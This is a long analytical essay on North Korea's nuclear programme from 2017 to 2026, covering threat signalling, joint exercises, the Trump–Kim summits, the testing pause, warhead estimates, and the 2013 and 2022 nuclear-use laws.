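No public evidence shows that Trump ordered an attack or that Kim prepared to launch one. The most worrying episode, reported in Bob Woodward's 2018 book *Fear*, was Trump's wish to announce on Twitter that the families of US troops would leave South Korea. A senior North Korean had told intermediaries that his government would take an evacuation as a sign of imminent attack, and Trump never sent the tweet. Woodward later reported that Kim had told Mike Pompeo, then Trump's envoy, that the two countries had come very close to war. Kim may have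 believed this, but he also had an interest in looking ready to fight.

David Kang, Cha's old opponent in the debate over deterrence, thinks the peninsula remains relatively stable. Idomoto and Kang (2025), in *The Bargaining Theory of War and North Korea*, start from the theory that wars break out when governments misjudge each other's strength or resolve, and they find surprisingly little such misjudgment in Korea. That describes the balance of forces in 2017 well, since nobody in Washington or Pyongyang expected to win a war without heavy losses. Their argument is less reassuring about the risk of a misread signal. On the night of 23 September, American bombers flew farther north along the coast than any had that century, and South Korean intelligence officials told lawmakers that North Korea seemed not to have noticed them at the time. A deliberate war was unlikely in 2017, but a move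 like the evacuation could have made Kim think one had begun.

### What makes a threat informative

A threat is informative if a government is more likely to make it when it means to act than when it does not. An observer learns almost nothing from a threat that a government repeats every month, but may still learn something from a sudden increase in threats.

Sukin, in *Why "Cheap" Threats Are Meaningful*, analysed North Korean propaganda from 1996 to 2018, using more than 124,000 articles from the state's Korean Central News Agency (KCNA). She found that North Korea makes threats when its enemies hold joint exercises or take steps, such as building missile defences, that could weaken its nuclear deterrent. As the number of threats rises, so does the chance of a military provocation, including a nuclear or missile test.

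Sukin's *Rattling the Nuclear Saber* (2023) measures these effects. KCNA publishes 49 threatening articles in an average month, and more than a third of the threats mention the exercises. Over the whole period North Korea carried out one provocation for every 78 threatening articles, so any single article is a poor warning. But in the ten days before a missile or nuclear test it made about three threats a day, nearly twice the rate of two months earlier. The chance of a provocation was below 40% in months with 25 or fewer threats and 60% to 80% in months with 75 or more. Part of that gap may exist only because both threats and missile tests became more common under Kim Jong Un. The weekly figures are a better measure. When KCNA published nine more threatening articles than usual in a week, the chance of a test the following week rose by 11 percentage points.

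These results are of very little help in predicting nuclear use. Suppose a surge of threats is twice as likely before a month with a provocation as before a quiet one. If the chance of a provocation was already 50%, a surge raises it to 67%. If the chance of a nuclear attack was one in 10,000, the same evidence raises it only to about two in 10,000. Even that estimate assumes that threats precede nuclear attacks as they precede tests, which can't be checked because North Korea has never carried out a nuclear attack.

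Sukin thinks that threats are most credible when a government repeats them and ties them to specific conditions. The Guam plan suggests that detail about the launch itself does not make up for vague conditions. It gave the flight time to the second, yet Kim could drop it without consequence because he had never said exactly what would make him go ahead.

### Do military exercises provoke the North?

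The United States and South Korea have trained together every year since 1976, and North Korea calls the drills rehearsals for invasion. Its threats may follow the drills, but researchers disagree about whether it also acts differently when they take place.

D'Orazio (2012), in *War Games*, counted North Korea's hostile words and hostile acts towards the United States and the South in each week from 1998 to 2010. The counts came from 6.5 million news documents, which software had processed to record who did what to whom. He compared ordinary weeks with the two weeks before a military exercise, the weeks of the exercise and the two weeks after. Only two of the twelve comparisons showed a significant increase, at the lenient threshold of a one in ten chance of a false alarm. D'Orazio concluded that the North is so hostile all year round that its reaction to exercises does not stand out.

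D'Orazio's two exceptions deserve more weight than he gives them. Both concern acts rather than words, and both came from the larger or more visible exercises. Hostile acts towards the South were about 70% more frequent than usual in the two weeks before an exercise, and about twice as frequent before a large one. Chance would produce at least one result that strong among twelve comparisons only about one time in twenty. The allies announce most drills in advance, so North Korea could well react early. The cause can also run the other way, as in 2010, when the allies held extra drills because the North had sunk the Cheonan. But leaving such cases out made no difference to D'Orazio's conclusions.

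Bernhardt and Sukin (2021), in *Joint Military Exercises and Crisis Dynamics on the Korean Peninsula*, used new data on exercises and on North Korean words and actions, and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that the North systematically responds with aggression, and responds more strongly to exercises that threaten it more. They also argue that the exercises do not deter North Korea, but their evidence on reactions does not establish this, since a drill could anger Kim and still make an invasion look hopeless.

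Two other studies support D'Orazio's finding, but neither is a strong test. Beyond Parallel's *How Provocative Are U.S.-ROK Exercises?* examined twelve years of spring exercises and found that relations stayed as good or as bad as they had been beforehand. It also found that small provocations around the exercises became more common after 2009, when the drills grew longer, and became more intense under Kim Jong Un. A study by A. A. C. Hess, summarized in the Peace Science Digest's *North Korea and the International Community*, compared 88 provocations from 2012 to 2016 with 257 possible triggers and found no strong correlation. But 257 triggers in five years is about one a week, so almost any provocation would have come soon after one.

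The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The average effect of exercises is small compared with North Korea's usual hostility, but the largest drills do seem to draw a response. D'Orazio's data also end before Kim Jong Un took power and missile tests became routine. The effect is hard to isolate in 2017 because North Korea launched missiles every month from February to September, with or without an exercise. Any reaction to the drills has so far stayed well below war, and alliances may be one reason. *Deterrence and Restraint* found that, across many countries, formal alliances reduce the escalation that joint exercises cause, because they deter adversaries while restraining the partners.

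### Did the threats win anything?

In the crises of 2013 and 2017, North Korea used nuclear threats to deter its enemies from attacking and to compel them to cancel exercises, lift sanctions and accept it as a nuclear power. They did not attack, but the exercises went ahead in both years, and the Security Council tightened sanctions four times in 2017 alone.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann would have predicted this. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), the two American political scientists studied more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. States with nuclear weapons got their way about 20% of the time, and states without them about 32%. They reason that such threats work best when a state can seize what it is demanding, or can carry out its threat without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are no use for seizing territory, and using one would have severe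 consequences for the attacker.

Their critics think that nuclear weapons bring more leverage. Matthew Kroenig, another American political scientist, looked at crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more warheads won about half the time, while the side with fewer won about one time in seven. Others fairly object that a government may give way before anyone makes an explicit threat, so a count of threats misses some successes. The dispute matters less for North Korea than for larger powers, because its arsenal is tiny beside America's and even Kroenig's findings suggest that it should usually lose a contest with Washington.

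The suspension of the exercises in 2018 is the best candidate for a success. McEachern records that North Korea offered in January 2015 to stop nuclear tests if the allies stopped their exercises. Washington refused then and again in January 2016, when Pyongyang repeated the offer. By June 2018 Kim had missiles that might reach American cities, and Trump agreed to much the same exchange. The arsenal probably made Kim a more important person to meet. But Kim gave something in return for the suspension, and Trump already disliked the exercises. 38 North's *Large-Scale Exercises on the Korean Peninsula* (2019) quotes Trump as saying he wanted to save "hundreds of millions of dollars" and had held this view long before he took office.

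Sukin suggests that North Korea may denounce each allied exercise with the more modest aim of keeping the next one from growing, since it cannot stop an exercise already planned. This would be deterrence, but an observer could hardly tell whether it had worked.

### Singapore and Hanoi

On New Year's Day 2018 Kim said he had a nuclear button on his desk and also offered to send athletes to the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Snyder thinks Kim's successful tests prompted the change of tone, and that Kim hoped to be accepted as a nuclear power and escape sanctions. On 20 April Kim told his party that the country no longer needed nuclear tests and would close its test site at Punggye-ri, as 38 North (2018) reported. He also halted long-range missile tests. In May his engineers blew up the entrances to the site's tunnels in front of foreign journalists but no inspectors.

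Trump and Kim met in Singapore on 12 June, the first meeting between a sitting American president and a North Korean leader. Their short joint statement promised new relations, efforts towards lasting peace, the return of soldiers' remains and work "towards complete denuclearization". It gave no dates and did not define denuclearization. Washington meant that North Korea would give up its nuclear weapons, while Pyongyang had long used the word to include an end to the American nuclear umbrella over the South. According to *Deterrence and Restraint* (2021), Trump afterwards announced an end to what he called "very provocative" and "very expensive" war games.

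Trump and Kim met again in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019. Kim offered to dismantle the facilities at Yongbyon that made plutonium and enriched uranium, with American experts watching. In return he wanted relief from five of the eleven UN sanctions resolutions, all from 2016 and 2017. His foreign minister called this partial relief because it covered only measures that hurt civilians. But those resolutions restricted coal, textiles, seafood and oil, and the Americans thought lifting them would give up most of their leverage. Trump asked for far more, including facilities outside Yongbyon, and gave Kim a paper calling on North Korea to hand over its weapons and fissile material. They left without signing anything.

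Each side had some reason to think the other was asking too much. Yongbyon was North Korea's only known source of plutonium, so closing it would have slowed the growth of the arsenal, but it would not have removed any existing warheads, and American intelligence believed that the North was enriching uranium elsewhere. Closing part of Yongbyon in exchange for lifting some sanctions might have suited both governments, but before the leaders arrived their officials had not agreed what "Yongbyon" included. Kim had travelled for more than two days by train and went home with nothing, which may have made him warier of summits. Governments can know each other's military strength well, as Idomoto and Kang argue, and still misjudge what the other will accept.

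The allies then replaced their two spring exercises with a smaller one called Dong Maeng, run mainly on computer simulations. In May 2019 North Korea resumed short-range missile launches, its first missile tests since the Hwasong-15, and Beyond Parallel lists nine days of launches by late August. Trump and Kim met briefly at the border in June. In July KCNA accused Washington of breaking its commitments and said North Korea was "gradually losing our justifications" for keeping its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *North Korea threatens ballistic escalation*. Talks between U.S. and North Korean officials in Stockholm collapsed in October. At a party meeting in late December Kim promised a new strategic weapon and "shocking" action, Shi reported in the South China Morning Post, and said he no longer felt bound by his pause in testing.

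| Limit from 2018–19 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| No North Korean nuclear tests | Still none by December 2026, though Kim has disowned the pledge |
| No intercontinental missile tests | Lapsed in early 2022 |
| Punggye-ri closed | North Korea began reopening a tunnel in 2022 |
| Dismantling Yongbyon | Never agreed; North Korea restarted the reactor in 2021 |
| No large allied exercises | Large field exercises resumed in August 2022 |

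### Nine years without a nuclear test

North Korea last conducted a nuclear test on 3 September 2017, as Metcalfe confirmed in September 2026 in *North Korea's nuclear tests have turned this mountain*. By 5 December 2026 it had gone nine years and three months without another, while its longest earlier gap was under four years. If it had kept testing at its average rate from 2006 to 2017, there would be only a 1% to 2% chance of a pause this long, so something has changed.

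Kim's pledge can explain the early part of the pause in nuclear testing, but not much of it after 2019, because he disowned the pledge and then resumed the intercontinental missile tests he had stopped along with the nuclear ones. He might still be holding back to avoid other consequences. In The Korea Times' *North Korea delays nuclear test due to pressure from China* (2022), the Korea specialist Ramon Pacheco Pardo says these include new sanctions and a longer wait for diplomacy. The North has made no new promise. In September 2026 it described an international appeal to halt nuclear tests as a "grave political provocation", according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *North Korea rejects call to halt nuclear tests* (2026).

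Another possibility is that Kim does not need a test, an explanation that Sydney Seiler, a senior US intelligence official, gave in January 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Intelligence Agencies*. Missiles need repeated flights to prove they are reliable, but a warhead design that worked in 2017 should work again. A test would also gain Kim less than it once did. APLN's *With US, China Variables, Does N. Korea's Calculus Really Point to 7th*, from a network of Asian and Pacific policy experts, argues that Pyongyang used to test partly to get Washington's attention but gave up on normal relations after 2019. But American and South Korean officials believed in 2022 that the North had finished preparing for a test, which Kim would hardly have done if he saw no use for one.

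China may also help explain why the nuclear tests stopped after 2017, when relations between the two countries were at their worst. Relations recovered from 2018. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that North Korea defied Beijing by testing in 2006 and 2017, but thinks its growing economic dependence makes Chinese opinion harder to ignore. The Washington Times (2022) reported the contrary view that Chinese pressure would fail because Kim wanted to prove that Beijing did not control him. Four more years without a test count against that prediction. Hong Min, a South Korean researcher, told The Korea Times that past tests came when North Korea was isolated, even from China, or had "technical and political needs". The claim about isolation could be disproved, but "political needs" could explain almost any test.

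The missile flights help to rule out the pledge as the main reason Kim has not held another nuclear test. They fit both of the other explanations, because China objects less to missile flights than to nuclear explosions, one of which shook towns on its side of the border in 2017, and because missiles need more testing than warheads. Most likely, a nuclear test would gain Kim little and would annoy the partner he most needs. He would be more likely to test if he had a new warhead design or quarrelled with Beijing.

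Trump tried again to meet Kim in November 2026, during a visit to China. North Korea appears to have tested a long-range missile engine at about that time, and Zwirko thought the test might be a deliberate rejection (*North Korea appears to have tested ICBM engine*, 2026). Days later Kim made his most significant inspection of nuclear warheads since 2023. Panda read it as a possible hint about what kind of arms control talks Kim would accept (*What Kim Jong Un's latest nuclear tour signals about his stance*, 2026). Any such talks would start from a worse position than Hanoi did. In December Zwirko reported that builders had begun a large new facility beside the main reactor at Yongbyon, the complex Kim had once offered to dismantle (*North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex*, 2026).

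## The size and survivability of the arsenal, 2018 to 2026

North Korea has not tested a nuclear weapon since 2017, but it has kept making the material for more. Its arsenal is probably much larger now than when Kim met Trump in Singapore, though nobody outside the country knows by how much. A larger arsenal could make nuclear war less likely if it convinces Kim that his weapons would survive an American attack, so he doesn't need to fire them early. But it could also give him more weapons that seem usable in battle.

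### Estimates of the number of warheads

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that North Korea had assembled around 60 warheads by January 2026 and had enough fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium) for at least 90. *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (Jung, 2025) reports that Lee Sang-kyu, a researcher at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses in Seoul, put the arsenal at 127 to 150 weapons in November 2025. South Korea's defence minister gave a range of 80 to 120 in August 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, cites an estimate of about 50 assembled warheads.

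These four counts are not all independent. The minister was repeating figures from private research groups and could not confirm them. The figure of 50 matches one that Kristensen, Korda and colleagues published in 2024.

Analysts cannot count the warheads, so they estimate how much fissile material North Korea has produced, divide by the amount each warhead needs, and subtract the material it has not yet made into weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has produced enough for 90 warheads, subtract 30 warheads' worth of unused material, and arrive at 60. The quantity of material is the hardest part to estimate. An appendix to their chapter, prepared for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, gives a range of 330 to 1,860 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025, along with about 40 kilograms of plutonium. The uranium range is so wide mainly because nobody outside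 the country knows how many centrifuges North Korea has run, or for how long.

The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons, as a standard accounting unit. This allows a rough calculation, though North Korea may use a different amount per warhead. If the uranium is 90% uranium-235, the published range is enough for 12 to 67 warheads. If a third of that uranium has not been assembled into weapons, the rest is enough for 8 to 45. Even with the plutonium added, that is too few for Kristensen and Korda's total of 90, so they must be assuming less uranium per warhead, a larger stock of uranium, or both. Lee attributes 115 to 131 of his weapons to uranium. At 25 kilograms of uranium-235 each, they would need 3.2 to 3.6 tonnes of uranium at the same enrichment, close to twice the top of the published range.

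Small changes in the assumptions can produce most of this disagreement. The table starts from Kristensen and Korda's figures and keeps the assembled share at two-thirds unless a row changes it.

| Change in assumptions | Warheads the material could make | Assembled warheads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 60 |
| Half as much material | 45 | 30 |
| 20% more material | 108 | 72 |
| Each warhead needs 20% more material | 75 | 50 |
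| Each warhead needs 20% less material | about 113 | 75 |
| North Korea has assembled everything it can | 90 | 90 |
| 20% more material, 20% less per warhead, everything assembled | 135 | 135 |

The last row falls within Lee's range, so his figure could be right without a large secret programme that other analysts have missed. Lee worked from production rates and may be counting material not yet made into weapons. Sixty is the safer figure for what Kim could fire today, and the higher estimates are better read as what he could have fairly soon.

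### The enrichment plants

The evidence that production is growing is much stronger than the evidence for any particular total. In a report dated 28 August 2026, the IAEA identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). The agency's analysts matched state media photographs of Kim's June visit with satellite images of a two-storey building under construction. The photographs show cascades (linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium in stages) on both floors, and the building has room for up to 28. When Hecker visited the older plant in 2010, his hosts told him it had six, though cascades differ in size. The IAEA also saw signs that an annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had begun operating in January 2026.

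Construction has since continued at the older Yongbyon plant, where builders started another extension in mid-September and finished the outside by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). Outside analysts believe there is a third enrichment site at Kusong. American intelligence broadly agrees with the IAEA. In April the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that North Korea was building a probable new enrichment plant at Yongbyon to increase production, according to the Congressional Research Service. Plutonium production continues too. In March a joint statement by Japan, the United States and South Korea cited IAEA findings that both Yongbyon reactors were operating and that there were signs of reprocessing, the step that separates plutonium from spent fuel (Permanent Mission of Japan in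 Vienna, 2026).

None of this evidence shows how much enriched uranium North Korea is producing. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, and satellite images cannot show whether the centrifuges are running or keep breaking down. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said in Seoul in April that the increase was "not easy to calculate" without a visit, although he expected it to be significant (Euronews, 2026).

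The Kangson annex started up too late to explain Lee's November 2025 estimate, but it makes his forecast more believable. Jung reports that Lee expects North Korea to have about 200 weapons by 2030 and more than 400 by 2040. To reach those totals, it would have to add roughly a dozen or more a year until 2030 and about 20 a year after that.

### Missiles against the United States

In January 2021 Kim announced a five-year plan to develop new weapons, including tactical warheads, solid-fuel intercontinental missiles and missiles that could each carry several warheads. The party congress of February 2026 focused more on building large numbers of the types already developed, according to 38 North's *North Korea Tests New Theater Launch Platforms* (2026).

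North Korea's intercontinental missiles are meant to make an American president hesitate before attacking North Korea or defending the South. The country has flown five types. The newest two, the Hwasong-18 and Hwasong-19, use solid fuel and first flew in 2023 and 2024. A larger missile, the Hwasong-20, appeared in October 2025, but the Congressional Research Service finds no sign that it has flown. The Defense Intelligence Agency assessed in 2025 that North Korea had only ten or fewer intercontinental missiles and might have 50 by 2035. Shorter-range missiles, such as the Hwasong-12 and Hwasong-16, may be able to reach the American bases on Guam.

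American intelligence agencies say the intercontinental missiles can reach the whole of the United States, but North Korea has still not shown that a warhead would arrive in working order. On a normal path to an American city, a warhead would enter the atmosphere at a shallower angle than in the steep test flights and have to withstand heat for longer. Kristensen and Korda know of no public evidence that North Korea has produced an operational warhead for an intercontinental missile, and they think it has not yet deployed a missile with several warheads. North Korea said a test of part of such a system in June 2024 had succeeded, but South Korean officials said it had failed.

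A full-range test over the Pacific would settle some of these doubts. But it would also send a missile towards the United States or over Japan, and the Americans could not be sure what it carried. So Kim has a reason to leave re-entry unproven even if his engineers are confident.

### Missiles against the South, and the first ships

Most North Korean launches in 2024 and 2025 were of a much smaller weapon, the KN-25, a cross between a rocket and a missile. It has flown about 400 kilometres in tests, far enough to hit most of South Korea. On 18 February 2026 officials presented Kim with 50 new launchers for it, each with five tubes, and North Korean media said factories had built them in two months. Together the launchers can carry 250 missiles, well above the assessed number of nuclear warheads, as 38 North points out.

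Many of those missiles must therefore be for conventional use. Salvoes of them could swamp air defences, damage airbases and hit the radars that the South uses to find North Korean artillery. A ruler who can hit an airbase with conventional missiles has less need to use a nuclear one, which is mildly reassuring. But South Korea cannot tell which launchers are nuclear. If allied aircraft bombed a KN-25 battery to protect an airbase, they might unintentionally destroy nuclear weapons, and Kim might conclude that they had begun to disarm him. Kristensen and Korda warn that missiles with both roles raise the risk of a conventional war turning nuclear by accident in this way.

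North Korea has other weapons that can reach South Korea and Japan. Kristensen and Korda list more than 100 launchers for the Nodong, a medium-range missile that it first displayed in 1993, as well as land-attack cruise missiles that fly low to avoid radar. State media have also shown a small tactical warhead that they say fits at least eight kinds of weapon, though nobody outside the country has been able to check that.

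The sea-based force is still at an early stage. In March 2026 North Korea's first modern destroyer, the Choe Hyon, launched 11 nuclear-capable cruise missiles over two days of trials. Kim wants to build two ships of destroyer size or larger every year until 2030, but the second ship of the class foundered at its launch in May 2025 and has needed repairs. The ships spread the weapons over more places, though 38 North expects each ship to be highly vulnerable in a war.

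A submarine would be much harder to find, but Kristensen and Korda do not think any North Korean submarine-launched missile is operational. The regime is building a nuclear-powered submarine. Lee doubts that its reactor, launch tubes or sonar are complete and expects a suitable reactor to take at least ten years to develop unless Russia secretly helps.

### Would enough weapons survive an attack?

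North Korea's best protection is that its launchers move. A missile on a truck can leave its base, hide under a bridge or in a tunnel, and fire from somewhere the attacker has not targeted. Solid fuel helps because the missile comes ready to fire. Crews usually have to fill a liquid-fuelled missile before launch, which takes time and needs a convoy of support vehicles that a satellite may spot. Tunnels in the mountains shelter launchers from view and from most bombs, though an attacker who finds the entrance can seal a launcher inside without destroying it.

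Mobile launchers are hard to find even in easier terrain than North Korea's. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's missile launchers across open desert for weeks, and the US Air Force's survey could not confirm that they had destroyed a single one. Surveillance has improved greatly since then. South Korea put five military spy satellites into orbit between late 2023 and late 2025, and American aircraft and satellites add to the coverage. The launchers that matter most to Washington, those for intercontinental missiles, may also be the easiest to track because they are huge and need good roads.

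The value of numbers shows up in a short calculation. Let s be the chance that any one missile survives a first strike, and w the chance that a surviving missile then works, gets past American defences and delivers a warhead that explodes. If North Korea has n such missiles, the chance that at least one warhead hits the United States is

1 − (1 − sw)ⁿ

The table uses invented values of s and assumes that w is 50%. The columns use the Defense Intelligence Agency's figures of ten missiles now and perhaps 50 by 2035.

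| Chance that each missile survives the strike | At least one hit, with 10 missiles | At least one hit, with 50 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | over 99% |
| 10% | 40% | 92% |
| 4% | 18% | 64% |

Even a very successful attack on ten missiles would leave an American president with a serious risk of losing a city, and few presidents would accept that risk unless they thought war was coming anyway. But on the same figures, with ten missiles and a 20% survival rate, there is a 35% chance that Kim could not hit the United States at all. His arsenal may therefore deter Washington without making him feel secure.

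More missiles also make American defences less effective. The United States has kept 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop long-range missiles, and would probably fire several at each incoming missile. It could do that against ten missiles but not 50, so w would rise as well.

The formula assumes that each missile succeeds or fails independently, which overstates North Korea's chances. If its re-entry vehicles have a flaw, they probably all have it, and 50 missiles would be no better than ten. An intelligence breakthrough could expose many launchers at once. Jeon Gyeong-ju, another researcher at the Korean defence institute, said that the North has "assembled the appearance" of a force able to fight a limited nuclear war, but that the force needs substantial improvement to be effective, Jung reports.

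North Korea is in a much stronger position against South Korea and Japan than against the United States. It has far more missiles that can reach them, it has flight-tested the short-range types many times, and re-entry is less demanding over a few hundred kilometres. No sensible planner could promise Seoul that a first strike would destroy every nuclear weapon that can reach South Korea. North Korea very probably already has a second-strike capability against both countries, and has a doubtful but improving one against the United States.

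### Does growth steady deterrence?

Ellsberg's "critical risk" helps to separate the two effects of a larger arsenal. It is the probability of being attacked above which Kim would do better to strike first, and it equals (N − F) / (N − B), where N is the value he places on no war, F on striking first and B on being struck first. Suppose these values are 60, 10 and 0. He would then fire first only if he thought an attack was at least 83% likely. If he has missiles that can survive an attack, being struck first is still a disaster, but it leaves him something to bargain with. If B therefore rises to 5, he would fire first only if he thought an attack was at least 91% likely.

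Tactical weapons can have the opposite effect. If Kim believes he could stop an invasion by hitting ports and airfields with small nuclear weapons, striking first looks less hopeless. If F rises to 25 and B stays at 0, the threshold falls to 58%. If both changes happen together, it is 64%, still well below where it started. The figures are invented, so they cannot show which change is larger in reality, but they do show that a bigger arsenal could be both harder to destroy and more likely to be used first.

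Kim could answer that NATO made a similar choice during the Cold War, when it deployed thousands of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe because it feared losing a conventional war. North Korea's conventional forces are much weaker than its enemies', and a threat to use small weapons against an invading army is easier to believe than a threat to destroy an American city and be destroyed in return. The argument has some force as long as an allied attack does not look imminent. It has much less in a crisis, because Kim would know that the allies would want to destroy his short-range launchers near the front before anything else.

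With a larger stock of nuclear material, scarcity also no longer does much to stop Kim from selling it. With enough uranium for 100 or more warheads, North Korea could sell some with little effect on its own arsenal, which was not true of its plutonium in 2007. The larger stock does not give Kim a reason to sell, and he could still face retaliation if a buyer used the material.

### Kim's call for more, November 2026

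On 25 November 2026, after Trump's unsuccessful approach, Kim inspected a base that makes nuclear material, another that makes what state media called nuclear-powered equipment, and the country's nuclear weapons institute. The Jerusalem Post noted that KCNA did not say where the sites were. KCNA reported that North Korea was systematically expanding its capacity to produce nuclear material, and quoted Kim as saying that the country should "focus on utilizing tactical nuclear weapons across multiple domains for different missions".

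Kim blamed the expansion on his enemies' "reckless nuclear arms build-up", which he called a "current and long-term, prospective threat", according to Xinhua's *Top DPRK leader inspects nuclear materials production sites* (2026). He may well believe this, but a ruler who had decided to expand anyway could give the same explanation. The new plants at Yongbyon and Kangson took years to build, and the February congress had already endorsed more warheads and nuclear weapons for the navy.

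More nuclear material would not necessarily make war more likely, since Kim could put the extra warheads on missiles he keeps hidden for retaliation. Wider tactical deployment is more worrying. If "multiple domains" means that ships, aircraft and front-line missile units will all hold nuclear weapons, many more officers will have physical access to them, and Kim will have to decide how much he trusts those officers.

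## Rules for nuclear use and the fear of decapitation, 2013 to 2026

Kim also has to decide what the officers who hold his nuclear weapons may do if he is dead or out of reach. He has some reason to fear a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill a state's leaders or cut them off from their forces. Since 2016 South Korea has threatened to answer a North Korean attack by striking the leadership. In early 2026 American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, and American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Since 2013 North Korea has published increasingly detailed rules for nuclear use. The rules serve both as instructions to its officers and as a warning to anyone considering killing Kim, so they are an uncertain guide to what he would do.

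### The laws of 2013 and 2022

North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, passed a nuclear law on 1 April 2013, during that spring's crisis, and replaced it on 8 September 2022. Jun Bong-geun, a South Korean security scholar, compares the two laws in APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, and Mansourov (2014) quotes much of the first in *Kim Jong Un's Nuclear Doctrine and Strategy*.

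| Subject | 2013 law | 2022 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for having the weapons | American hostility and nuclear threats | No reason given |
| Purpose | Deter aggression, repel it and retaliate | Deter war, and repel the enemy and win if deterrence fails |
| When North Korea may use them | Against an invasion or attack by a hostile nuclear state | In five situations, some of which need only an imminent attack |
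| States without nuclear weapons | Safe unless they join a nuclear state's attack | The same |
| Who gives the order | The Supreme Commander of the army | The president of State Affairs, with a new command body to assist him |
| If an attack endangers nuclear command | No provision | An automatic and immediate nuclear strike |
| Worldwide disarmament | Supported | Not mentioned |

Kim holds both titles, so the new law did not change who decides. Its English text puts the nuclear forces under his "monolithic command", according to the Russian news agency TASS. Lee Sang-kyu, the South Korean researcher with the high warhead estimate, thinks the change of title moved the decision from the army to the state, where political considerations count as well as military ones. In APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, he expects the new command body to include senior party, state and military figures.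 Jun expects the body's role to be nominal and is more worried by a clause that requires the forces to be ready to launch on order "in any conditions and circumstances". This implies a higher state of alert than most smaller nuclear powers keep.

CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists the five situations in which the 2022 law allows nuclear use:

- An enemy has attacked with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, or is about to.
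- An enemy has attacked the leadership or the nuclear command body with any kind of weapon, or is about to.
- An enemy has made a deadly attack on important strategic targets, or is about to.
- North Korea has no other way to stop a war from expanding and to seize the initiative.
- Some other event has caused a catastrophic crisis for the state's existence and the people's safety.

Under these rules, North Korea could use nuclear weapons if a single conventional bomb hit a command bunker, or if a report said one was coming. Kim decides what counts as imminent. Jun thinks the wording about a catastrophic crisis is broad enough to cover political or economic trouble at home. A nuclear strike would probably not help Kim against a coup or a food riot, so the clause may be meant to warn foreigners not to exploit one.

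Analysts disagree about how much the 2022 law changed. CSIS called it a remarkable departure that lowered the threshold for nuclear use. *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy* (2022), from the South Korean diplomatic institute IFANS, describes a shift from last resort to possible first use in a conventional war. But Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, thinks the central strategy has stayed the same since 2013. Ankit Panda agrees in 19FortyFive's *North Korea Showcases to the World Its Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, because the 2013 and 2022 laws give the weapons the same two purposes, deterring a war and repelling an invasion.

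The earlier evidence supports Davenport and Panda. Mansourov concluded in 2014 that Kim had already reserved the right to strike first. The 2013 promise to spare non-nuclear states also offered little protection to South Korea and Japan, which would probably help the United States in any war. The 2022 law repeats that promise and still calls nuclear weapons a last resort. By then, though, North Korea had many more short-range missiles, which made first use more practical than in 2013.

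Under a new clause, if an attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. Panda interprets this as a warning that killing Kim, or cutting him off with bombs or a cyberattack, would not prevent retaliation. The clause is an example of what Ellsberg called binding oneself irrevocably. A threat to retaliate after Kim's death is hard to believe, because by then he would have nothing to gain from it and his officers would have a great deal to lose. If the strike were automatic, their reluctance would not matter. But North Korea would have the same reason to publish the clause even if no such arrangement existed.

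Neither law binds Kim, since the assembly that passed them would rewrite them whenever he asked. Davenport makes this point about the 2022 law's ban on transferring nuclear weapons and technology, which is inconsistent with North Korea's past sales.

### Why a weaker state might fire early

Vipin Narang, the American political scientist who wrote with Panda on the stability–instability paradox, has a theory of why a state would threaten nuclear war over a conventional attack. His *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014) sorts the smaller nuclear powers by how they plan to use their weapons. China and India have planned mainly to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Pakistan, which expects to lose a long war against India's larger army, threatens to use nuclear weapons early against invading troops. Narang calls Pakistan's strategy asymmetric escalation, and in 2017 he argued that Kim had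 good reason to adopt it.

North Korea would lose a conventional war against the alliance. The United States needs time to bring in reinforcements, which would arrive through a few ports and airfields in South Korea and Japan and on Guam. The argument is that Kim could hit some of these with shorter-range nuclear missiles, which would slow the invasion and shock his enemies. He would keep his intercontinental missiles in reserve and threaten to destroy American cities if the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons or marched on Pyongyang. If the threat worked, the war would stop with him still in power.

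He could lose this option by waiting. If allied aircraft destroyed a fifth of his remaining nuclear launchers each day, he would have about half the original number after three days and a fifth after a week, while the troops he wanted to keep out were landing. A stronger state can wait to see how the war goes because it does not expect to lose its weapons in the meantime.

Narang's version depends on the missiles that can reach the United States. Without them, Kim would have nothing left to deter American retaliation after his first strike. Mansourov, writing three years before North Korea tested an intercontinental missile, thought Kim would have to fire his whole arsenal at once or lose it. He quoted Kim as telling the army to reduce everything to ashes "at a single nuclear strike".

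There is some evidence that North Korea practises for the kind of war Narang describes. In October 2022 state media reported two weeks of drills in which missile units rehearsed nuclear attacks on South Korean airfields and ports. But drills are also a way to frighten people. The plan's serious weakness is that it assumes an American president would stop fighting after a nuclear attack that had probably killed thousands of American troops. The allies have promised a "swift, overwhelming and decisive response" that would end the regime, though the Carnegie Endowment notes that they do not say how. That threat would deter Kim much less if he believed the allies were already trying to overthrow him.

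### South Korea's plans to strike launchers and leaders

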